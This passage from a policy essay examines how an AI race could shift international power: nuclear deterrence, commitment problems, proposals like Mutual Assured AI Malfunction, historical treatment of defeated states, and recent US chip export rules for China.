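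Explosive growth could give a leader more drones, ships and missiles than everyone else combined. Fearon thinks the leader still couldn't safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja say the main danger is that the leader could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone could respond. They think this might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence altogether.

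Much of this disagreement is about how long rivals would have to adapt. Fearon argues that they would have a chance to do so because even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before it can be used. Many of their countermeasures, such as decoys and better hiding places, don't need advanced AI. His argument is strong if economies grow several times as fast as they do today, but much weaker if they double every month, as Hanson thought possible. At that rate, a leader's economy would double sixty times while its rival spent five years building submarines.

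Nuclear weapons also deter some threats better than others. Fearon expects them to deter an invasion to overthrow a government, but he accepts that early users of military AI might seize less important territory. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and China might use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A government is even less likely to risk its cities in a nuclear war over export markets it has lost to a richer country or an asteroid that country has claimed.

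### The promise a stronger leader cannot make

A rival that expects its deterrent to fail may attack before that happens. Fearon explained why in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement should usually be better for both sides than fighting. But a settlement may depend on a country staying generous after it becomes strong enough to stop. Since no authority can force that country to keep its word, its rival may fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

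Suppose a leader and its rival are dividing something worth 1 this year and *F* over all later years. If the rival fights now, it wins everything with probability q₁ but loses *c* either way. If it waits, the leader grows stronger, and the rival's chance of winning falls to q₂.

1. Fighting now is worth q₁(1 + F) − c to the rival.
2. If the rival waits, the most that the leader can give it this year is everything now at stake, which is worth 1.
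3. Later, the leader has no reason to give the rival more than it could get by fighting then. That is worth q₂F − c, or nothing if the war would cost more than the rival could expect to win.

The rival therefore attacks now if:

q₁(1 + F) − c > 1 + max(0, q₂F − c)

Let *F* be 9, let a war cost each side 1, and let the rival's chance of winning drop from 40% to 10%.

| Outcome | Value to the rival | Value to the leader |
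|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks now | 3 | 5 |
| The rival receives 35% of everything, now and later | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| The leader gives up everything this year and keeps everything later | 1 | 9 |

Both countries would be better off with the 35% settlement than with a war. But once the leader has grown stronger, it can save 3.15 by breaking its promise, and the rival would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain. Knowing this, the rival attacks now. The leader can't prevent the attack by compensating the rival in advance, because everything the leader can offer this year is worth only 1.

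Unlike in the models of enmity, neither side needs to be mistaken about the other or hate it, and the leader might even sincerely intend to share.

If the rival's later chance of winning were at least one third, the leader could offer enough this year to prevent war. A slow decline in the rival's power is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid changes in power also explain why countries may fight when striking first brings an advantage or when they are bargaining over something that would make its owner stronger.

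AI could create an unusually severe commitment problem if it caused such a change within a year or two. Hendrycks and Khoja make much the same argument when they write that American assurances that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Bargaining over chips could create the same problem, since a country that gives up chips also gives up future power. But the gaps between the best American and Chinese models have so far been much too small to cause anything like a fall from 40% to 10%, so a preventive attack makes sense only to a government that expects the gap to become far larger.

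### Attacking an AI project

A preventive attack is one a country makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND examines how a country might preventively attack AI development. It could bomb data centres or power stations, hack computers, steal or corrupt models, or kidnap and kill researchers. Governments have used or considered almost all of these methods to stop others from getting nuclear weapons.

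A government would need both a motive to attack and a belief that attacking was better than waiting. Mueller notes that governments usually don't reach this conclusion, but Japan did in 1941, when its leaders started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. Or they might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use, in which case destroying the laboratories would destroy what they wanted to copy.

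Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, is RAND's best-known study of the subject and sets out the variables that make such attacks more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarised the answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Even if Fearon is right that AI will never defeat nuclear deterrence, a frightened government might attack because it thought he was wrong. For this reason, Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. AI companies, however, have an incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic forecasts attract investors.

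He describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden data centres and keep spare capacity elsewhere | It is expensive, and the attacker can choose whatever remains vulnerable |
| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | The attacker may expect to escape blame, or doubt that the victim would risk a larger war |
| Reassure | Share technology, or leave some AI facilities exposed to attack | Sharing strengthens the rival, and it may not believe the promises |

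A country can't pursue all of these fully at once. Protecting facilities from attack doesn't reassure a nervous rival, and weapons built for retaliation could also be used to strike first. But some measures, such as building backup facilities and improving the technology for tracing cyberattacks, have little downside because they don't threaten anyone. The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in 2026 relies heavily on this kind of resilience.

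Mueller expects the American nuclear arsenal to deter any attack large enough to cripple the country's AI industry, and he says much the same about China's arsenal. Small attacks are harder to deter because the victim is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a damaged power line.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of such attacks, a plan they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any country made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supplies for AI training among the possible targets.

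MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, rivals threaten to act before the dangerous AI exists. If MAIM succeeded, it would avoid the commitment problem, because the leader would never get overwhelming power and so would not need to promise to use it kindly.

MAIM also resembles a 2023 proposal by Yudkowsky, one of the participants in the 2008 debate. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts, he called for an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI, with countries willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Under such an agreement, everyone would at least know which projects were forbidden, whereas under the simplest form of MAIM, each government decides that for itself.

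*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents, including the sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear, though North Korea still got nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence of how two great nuclear powers would behave.

#### Can rivals see what they need to stop?

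MAIM requires each side to know when the other is getting close. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies could count chips and data centres more easily than they could notice a better algorithm. American officials and AI developers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold also points out that a breakthrough could happen in any of a dozen or more laboratories, and might spread too fast for a government to respond. Espionage is also a problem in itself, because a spy who can monitor a project can probably steal from it.

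A country that waits until it is certain that a rival's project is dangerous may act too late, but one that acts earlier may attack a harmless project. Suppose a government thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and expects the attack to work. It should then attack as soon as it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10%. If its estimates are accurate, an attack at that threshold will hit a harmless project about nine times out of ten. The other side can make the same calculation, and each may decide to strike because it expects the other to.

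Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear explosion is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, but that there is no agreed point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

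Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments don't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by shutting down its power grid. They also suggest a fairly specific warning sign, which is many AIs designing their own successors without human involvement. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. If it took days, governments would have to agree on an earlier sign and allow inspections.

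A threat can work without an exact boundary, but the comparison with the power grid doesn't solve Arnold's problem. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company might automate its research inside a data centre that looks the same from outside as it did the month before.

#### Could sabotage work?

The ability to damage AI facilities may not be enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that laboratories have remarkably poor security, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

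An attacker might not need to destroy every data centre if it could delay the leading project by corrupting its software or cutting off its chips. But a delay would help only if the attacker used the time to catch up or negotiate, and the victim would probably protect the project better afterwards. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

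Hendrycks and Khoja quote a simpler objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, that threatening to sabotage a country's AI project gives it little reason to stop, because it would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can still be useful if the country continues, because the country must spend money on protection and may choose less alarming research methods. They add that a country that refused inspections and ignored milder attacks would reveal hostile intentions, which would help others justify stronger measures.

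The first part of that reply is reasonable, but the second isn't very reassuring, because it describes how a conflict might escalate after deterrence had failed. A country might also refuse inspections because it feared that inspectors would steal its secrets, not because it meant to conquer anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best defence is that MAIM's critics often object to dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Governments will spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not anyone calls it MAIM. That makes it sensible to discuss warning signs and ways to avoid escalation, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage is safer than quiet preparation and better defences. Another reason for doubt, which the Lowy Institute describes, is that a government that expects the first AGI to bring supremacy may release an unfinished, unsafe system to beat its rival, and a threat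 of sabotage could make it hurry more.

#### Making progress visible

Inspections would address both the commitment problem and the fear of a surprise. In the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests accounting for how countries and companies use their computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could estimate its total computing power and subtract the uses they could explain. Brundage calls the remainder "dark compute". Reducing it would make a large project harder to hide, though it would not reveal a new algorithm that needed few chips.

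Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less optimistic about inspecting AI, because civilian and military systems look so similar that inspectors would have to examine commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Governments could then learn something about each other's weapons without seeing all of each other's secrets. But a civilian AI that designs better AI might shift power more than any weapon, and making military AI recognisable would not limit it.

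### What losers keep if they can still hurt the winner

Suppose the rival in the example has a secure deterrent that guarantees it 30% of what is at stake in later years, worth 2.7, because the leader would not risk nuclear retaliation to take that share. The leader then needs to offer only another 0.3 this year to match the 3 that the rival expected from attacking. The rival no longer relies on a promise, so it has less reason to start a war. The leader also has a selfish reason to leave the rival something.

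The power to retaliate therefore makes the inequality less severe and also improves how a leader is likely to treat the losers. It works even if the leader is a hundred times as rich, provided that the deterrent survives and both sides know it. The most dangerous time may be when the rival still has its weapons but expects to lose their protection soon. A leader that wanted to avoid an attack could leave its rival's submarines alone, even if it had the technology to track them. (It would have to convince the rival that it was doing so.)

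Nuclear deterrence protects a government more reliably than it protects its people. North Korea's rulers can feel fairly safe from invasion, but most North Koreans are poor, and nuclear weapons have not given them a share in South Korea's prosperity. A nuclear-armed loser in an AI race might similarly keep its territory and political system while falling further behind in medicine, income and science. If a tolerable outcome is one in which the losers have property, safety and the means to catch up, this one would be only partly tolerable.

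Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some might rely on an ally's, but they would have to believe that the ally would risk its own cities to defend them against a much stronger opponent. Others might try to build their own, but this could provoke the preventive attacks the weapons were meant to deter.

Fearon also expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones, easier for small groups and individuals to obtain. A winner might then have to fear many more people, but this would not protect the losers the way a government's arsenal does, because a government can promise not to use its weapons if others leave it alone, and nobody can promise that on behalf of everyone who might build such weapons. The winner might respond by watching everyone more closely and sharing less of its technology, even with people who had never threatened it.

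## How past winners treated those they defeated or outpaced

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) compares victory in a major war to a windfall of power and describes three ways to use it. The winner can dominate the losers, abandon them, or accept some limits on its own power in return for an order they will support. The third option works only if weaker states stop expecting the winner to dominate or abandon them. The United States came close to trying all three after the world wars, so its record is a good place to look for why a winner changes its approach.

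### Germany after 1918

Under the Treaty of Versailles of June 1919, Germany lost all its colonies, about 13% of its territory in Europe and a tenth of its people. The Allies limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having submarines or an air force. They had kept up their naval blockade for eight months after the fighting stopped, while many Germans went hungry. In 1921 they set reparations at 132 billion gold marks, though they had little hope of collecting more than about 50 billion. When Germany fell behind, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main coal and steel region, in January 1923. Germany had paid roughly 20 billion marks by the time payments ended in 1932, much of it borrowed from foreign lenders who were never repaid.

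The Treaty of Versailles imposed harsh terms on Germany but left it united and its factories standing. Germans therefore kept the means to catch up, and many wanted revenge. Within about twenty years, Germany was strong enough to conquer France.

President Woodrow Wilson hoped to bind winners and losers together in the League of Nations, but the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920, so the United States never joined. France also lost the American military guarantee that Wilson had promised, which gave French leaders more reason to keep Germany weak. The United States, the strongest of the winners, had treated Germany fairly mildly, but it then left Germany to France, which was more afraid of it.

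### Germany and Japan after 1945

In the Second World War the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. In 1944 the American Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed destroying or removing the industry of the Ruhr so that Germany could never fight again. Newspapers soon reported the plan, and Joseph Goebbels used it to persuade Germans to keep fighting. Walled in Berlin, a history blog, recounts General George Marshall's complaint that German resistance had stiffened as a result. His complaint is only anecdotal evidence, but it illustrates how plans for harsh treatment can make a war harder to end.

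The Allies never adopted the Morgenthau Plan, but it influenced the first rules for the American occupation of Germany, known as JCS 1067. According to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), American officers were to treat Germany as an enemy state, exclude Nazis from public life and prevent friendly contact between soldiers and Germans. The economic section, quoted in Military Wiki's *Morgenthau Plan*, prohibited steps towards Germany's "economic rehabilitation". By March 1946 the food ration in the British zone had fallen to about 1,000 calories a day.

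American policy toward Germany changed in July 1947, when a new directive, JCS 1779, declared that Europe's prosperity required a productive Germany. The Allies raised the limit on German steel production from 25% to 50% of pre-war capacity. Under the Marshall Plan that followed, the United States gave Western Europe, including West Germany, $13 billion between 1948 and 1951, mostly as grants, according to Ritschl's *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*. A separate American relief programme had been paying for food and fertiliser in western Germany since 1946.

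American policy toward Japan changed in a similar way. The first plans would have shipped many of Japan's factories to the countries it had invaded, but by 1949 Washington had abandoned most of this and was concentrating on recovery. The occupiers also wrote a new constitution, gave women the vote and forced landlords to sell land to their tenants. They kept the emperor on the throne. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned Washington in January 1946 that putting him on trial might require a million more troops.

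The United States fought Japan in the spirit of Hanson's total war. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, yet a few years later the United States was paying for Japan's recovery. A belief in total war can therefore explain how a state fights without explaining how it treats an enemy it has completely defeated.

### Why American policy changed

American officials were open about their self-interest in the Marshall Plan. The Marshall Foundation's *Marshall Plan 1947 1997 A German View* (2014) quotes Allen Dulles, later head of the CIA, who called the plan "not a philanthropic enterprise" but a response to the communist challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* lists its three aims as restarting economic growth in Europe, stopping the spread of communism and building a healthy world economy. A prosperous Germany would be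 less likely than a hungry one to turn to Moscow, and could help defend Western Europe. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, ten years after Germany's defeat.

Fear of the Soviet Union was probably the main reason for the scale of the aid, but the harsh policy toward Germany had begun to fail before that fear reached its height. The occupying armies had to feed Germans whom their own rules kept out of work, and Germany's neighbours needed its coal and steel. Former President Herbert Hoover reported in March 1947 that Germany could not become a farming country unless the Allies killed or moved 25 million people. Without the Soviet Union, the United States might still have eased its policy, though Congress would have been much less likely to approve billions of dollars for a recent enemy.

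The United States could also easily afford to be generous, since its factories had survived the war. The Marshall Plan cost a little over 1% of American output over the years it ran. *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) puts the aid at little more than 2% of Western Europe's national income, so Europeans must have done most of the rebuilding themselves. Oliver Franks, a British official who helped organise the programme, judged it a success because industrial production had risen 25% above its pre-war level within two years and Europe's dollar deficit had fallen from $8.5 billion to $1 billion by the end of 1950.

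The Soviet Union, which had defeated Germany alongside the United States, treated its part of the country very differently. It dismantled factories, tore up railway track and took a share of current production until 1953. It was much poorer than the United States, had lost about 27 million people to the German invasion, and needed the machines. Like the United States, it had a third power to fear, but it took reparations anyway. A common enemy therefore seems to make a winner generous mainly when the winner can afford it.

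### When restraint pays

Ikenberry thinks the United States also gained from limiting its own power. Between 1944 and 1951 it created or joined the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. These gave weaker countries some say in how the United States used its power, and in return they accepted an order that favoured American interests. Losing matters less in such an order because the rules limit what a winner can do with a temporary advantage. Ikenberry believes this helps explain why Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO with so little resistance, since they thought Western institutions made others less likely to exploit their weakness.

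Ikenberry also expects a larger power gap to make such bargains easier, because a very strong winner can do without short-term gains and weak states have more reason to want protection against it. This is encouraging for the losers of an AI race only if the winner cares about the long term and cannot simply dominate throughout it.

Suppose domination would bring the winner a gain of *d* a year, after the cost of enforcing it, for the *T* years that its lead lasts. An order that others accept would bring a smaller gain of *r* a year, but for a longer period of *N* years. Ignoring interest, restraint pays if:

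rN > dT

If domination brings 10 a year for 20 years and the accepted order brings 6 a year for 50, domination yields 200 in total and the accepted order yields 300. If the lead also lasts 50 years, domination yields 500. An AI project that expected to stay ahead permanently would therefore have no reason of this kind to share power. Easier enforcement would also raise *d*.

Ikenberry's examples are also favourable. *Review by Alex Roland* (2003) notes that the book concentrates on "non-predator" states, whose war aims went beyond acquiring power and territory. It adds that the United States created two orders after 1945. One used rules to bind together its allies and the enemies it had defeated, and the other used economic and military power to confront the communist countries. Germany and Japan ended up in the first order, and the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, in the second.

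Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can restrain the state that dominates them. The record gives him some support. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, its central promise under the Bretton Woods system, and nobody could make it resume. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, considers how his own argument stands up to later events, including the Iraq War. Institutions seem to make breaking its word more damaging for a strong state without preventing it from doing so.

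### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In June 1946, it offered to give up this monopoly. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, no government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would destroy its bombs last, after the inspections were working.

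The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls later. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because neither side would give up its advantage first. Stalin had little reason to trust an authority in which America's friends would have a majority, and he already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one.

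The United States withheld atomic bomb technology even from an ally. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but a US law of August 1946 ended almost all cooperation with them. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. President Truman's government never adopted either idea. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war for peace in August 1950, the State Department disowned his speech.

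The United States showed this restraint partly because it had very few atomic bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon reported on a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the bombs to kill up to 2.7 million people, a tenth of Soviet deaths in the Second World War, and to reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

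The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and in June 1948 blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped for atomic weapons. The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not make him lift the blockade quickly or leave Eastern Europe.

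American leaders also felt less need to hurry because intelligence analysts mistakenly thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But the shortage of bombs does not fully explain American restraint, since Truman still rejected a preventive war in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. NSC-68, an official review that April, warned that a first strike might not win and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

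The American atomic monopoly is only moderately reassuring as a precedent for AI, because a bomb could destroy Moscow but could not run factories, guard prisoners or collect taxes in a country of 180 million people. An AI that could do these jobs would be much more useful for coercion. It might also multiply faster than the atomic stockpile did, because copying a program takes far less time than producing plutonium.

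### Societies with an industrial lead

The industrial powers of the nineteenth century could station soldiers and officials abroad for the long term. They competed with each other, and most of the people they dominated never got a treaty protecting them. In June 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that mostly British traders had been importing illegally. In response, Britain sent a few thousand soldiers, along with steamships that could tow its guns up China's rivers. Under the 1842 Treaty of Nanking, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars, partly for the opium. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace, and the resulting agreements allowed the opium trade and opened more ports.

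Britain did this with the smaller economy. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China's output in 1820 was about six times Britain's, because China had far more people. His estimates of income per person, which the Maddison Project continues to revise, show how the gap later grew.

| Year | Western Europe's income per person relative to China's | Relative to India's |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
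| 1820 | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1870 | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 1913 | 6.3-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 1950 | 10-fold | 7.4-fold |

Income estimates for 1800 are uncertain. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* describes "almost no income gap" between the world's regions, whereas Maddison estimates that Western Europe was already twice as rich. Either way, the gap was small when Britain forced China to open its ports. Britain's advantage in ships and guns made the inequality severe long before incomes differed ten-fold. A small gap in AI capability is therefore reassuring only if it does not produce a larger gap in weapons.

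Most of the later divergence came from growth in Europe. Between 1820 and 1950, Western Europe's income per person rose 3.8-fold, while India's rose by about 16% and China's fell by about 27%. These figures do not measure how much of Asia's stagnation foreign powers caused. China also suffered the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people, and some historians think India would have industrialised slowly even without British rule. By 2018, after decades of independence and trade, Western Europe was only about three times as rich as China and six times as rich as India, so losers can recover from a gap that looked permanent.

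The gap with China took 130 years to grow from two-fold to ten-fold. If a leader reached Sytsma's 100-fold gap in twenty years, with the gap growing by a constant percentage each year, the same change would take about seven years. A government would have much less time to copy the leader's technology, or even to realise that it had to.

#### Labour, trade or land

Britain's aims in a place strongly affected how it ruled there. In China it mostly wanted trade, so it took ports and left the emperor to govern. In India it also wanted taxes and soldiers. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British officials governed about 300 million people with the help of Indian clerks, police and troops. Because the British depended on these people, they had to pay and sometimes conciliate them, and after the rebellion of 1857 they promised to respect Indian religions and the treaties with Indian princes.

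Some past winners treated people badly even though they needed their work. During the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed several million people, the East India Company kept collecting most of its taxes. King Leopold of Belgium, who owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908, needed Africans to gather rubber, and his agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people who failed to deliver. Slave owners in the Caribbean often found it cheaper to buy new workers than to keep existing ones healthy. A winner's need for labour gives losers some bargaining power only if they can refuse to work and the winner cannot easily replace them.

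Where settlers wanted land and had little use for local workers, the losers could fare even worse. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. By the time the government settlement moved to Oyster Cove in 1847, disease, killings and deportation had left only 47 people in it, although others survived elsewhere and have many descendants today. Disease caused much of the loss in Australia and the Americas, so motives alone do not explain the different outcomes. The settler colonies are still an alarming precedent for how an AI winner might treat the losers if it wants land, energy or minerals and has machines to do the work.

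### Can a conqueror make a modern country pay?

How much a conqueror profits depends on what it can take and how much it must spend on control. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) studied occupations of industrial societies, including German rule in Belgium and Western Europe, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc, and found that ruthless conquerors could suppress resistance and force the losers to cooperate. Occupied France, for example, paid Germany 400 million francs a day from 1940 for the supposed cost of its own occupation. Liberman estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered industrial country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

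Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that a modern population may not rise up against an invader, but thinks Liberman's sample makes conquest look easier than it is. Liberman could include only countries that an invader had defeated and controlled firmly enough to exploit. The French may have been easier to exploit for some of the same reasons they were easier to defeat. Britain in 1940, Vietnam and Afghanistan are missing because their opponents never gained that much control.

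Brooks also argues that the most recent case, the Soviet empire, points the other way. He cites an estimate that the empire cost 3% of Soviet national product in 1980. Of this, 64%, or nearly 2% of national product, was spent in Eastern Europe, whose armies might not have fought for Moscow. In 1988 a report put the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion, which shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman counts those countries' own military spending as a benefit to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union soon decided that the empire was not worth keeping.

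Wealth has also become harder to seize. An invader can carry off grain or machine tools, but Brooks points out that much of a modern economy's wealth consists of what people know. Skilled workers may flee, leaving specialised machines less useful, and investors will not finance risky ideas if a conqueror can confiscate the profits. Liberman counters that people who no longer grow their own food will work for a conqueror rather than starve, and that computers and cameras help the police at least as much as the resistance.

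Advanced AI would weaken Brooks's argument more than Liberman's. If AI did a country's skilled work, much of its wealth would be in chips, power stations and files. An invader could use these without the losers' help, and could copy the files. The losers might delete their models or wreck their data centres first, but a winner with better AI would hardly need those models. It would be more interested in the losers' land, electricity and minerals, which nobody can delete or carry away.

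### Which reasons for restraint would survive?

The table sets out the influences that appear in these cases and how advanced AI might change them.

| Reason to spare or help the losers | Past example | Likely effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The winner needs their labour | British rule in India relied on Indian soldiers and clerks | Disappears if machines work better and more cheaply |
| The winner wants to trade with them | Britain opened China's ports but left most of the country to the emperor | Weakens if the winner can make almost everything itself |
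| The winner wants allies | The United States rebuilt West Germany and Japan | Lasts only while another power is worth fearing |
| Control is expensive | MacArthur kept the Japanese emperor | Weakens as machines take over policing and administration |
| The winner expects its lead to shrink | The United States accepted common rules after 1945 | Disappears if the lead looks permanent |
| The winner thinks cruelty is wrong | Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire | Can survive, and matters more as the other reasons weaken |
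| People at home can object | The Congo scandal forced Leopold to give up his colony | Depends on whether they keep any power over the AI |

This list can't support a forecast because it rests on a handful of cases, several of which involve the United States. In 1945 the United States was rich, democratic, far from the losers and afraid of the Soviet Union, so historians cannot tell how much each factor mattered. Germany's division comes closest to an experiment, but its occupiers differed in wealth, wartime losses and ideology. Ikenberry chose comparatively moderate winners and Liberman chose countries that had already lost, so combining their cases does not correct the bias in either set.

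The need for labour is the reason most directly at risk. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that even feudal lords, who ruled by force, needed people to grow their food and run their estates. Industrial elites paid for schools and accepted wider voting rights partly because they needed skilled workers and feared strikes. Like Shulman, he thinks machines could end this dependence, which would leave the elite with no material interest in other people's health, skills or welfare.

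Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, by which he means the collapse of skills and social ties as much as the seizure of land. A student who hears that an AI programs better than 85% of competitors may decide not to learn programming, which will make the next generation easier to replace. People who stop practising one skill may get worse at others, children no longer have skilled adults to learn from, and each step gives firms another reason to automate. Carvalho compares this with indigenous communities that lost their land, children, rituals and traditional work, and then found it hard to join the new economy or return to the old one.

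The comparison is useful because it shows how people could lose the means to catch up without anyone planning it. But colonial governments took land and children by force, whereas Carvalho's students make choices that schools and governments could influence. Disease and military defeat also have no obvious counterpart in his account, so the colonial record can illustrate the process but provides little evidence of how probable it is. Carvalho acknowledges that AI now makes workers more productive in several fields, and presents the collapse as an unlikely extreme, not a prediction.

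MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) compares AI to colonialism in a different way, arguing that AI enriches a powerful few by dispossessing communities that have been dispossessed before. Those communities still have something the AI industry wants, whereas most people in Carvalho's scenario eventually don't, so they would be even less able to bargain. He thinks poorer countries might keep some influence through rare minerals, and that cheap AI that anyone could run would reduce the danger by giving every country its own.

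Trade and alliances would protect fewer people. A winner might still buy minerals from a country whose workers it did not need, as oil companies have often done, but the payments could go to a small ruling group. If two powers emerged from the race, each might seek allies among poorer countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. That rivalry brought aid to some countries and coups and proxy wars to others, and it most helped those that a superpower valued enough to keep prosperous.

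Winners' beliefs about right and wrong do not depend on how useful the losers are. In 1833, after decades of public campaigning, the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to the slave owners and nothing to the freed people. In 1840 the House of Commons came within nine votes of censuring the government over the Opium War. In 1857 it did condemn the government's conduct in China, by 16 votes, but the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election and won.

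## How the holders of today's AI lead treat others

In the 1840s Britain used its warships to make China open its ports to trade, whereas the United States now uses its lead in AI chips to limit what China can buy. American officials agree that American companies should stay ahead, but since 2025 they have changed their minds several times about how much those companies may sell to China.

### Chips for a rival

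The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for Chinese customers, but let Nvidia sell it again a few months later. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

A January 2026 US rule set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials, who had previously presumed they would refuse applications, would now judge each one on its merits. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did.

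Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent could receive 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as linked to the Chinese military. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), former US official Chris McGuire questions whether anyone seriously reviewed the risk to national security.

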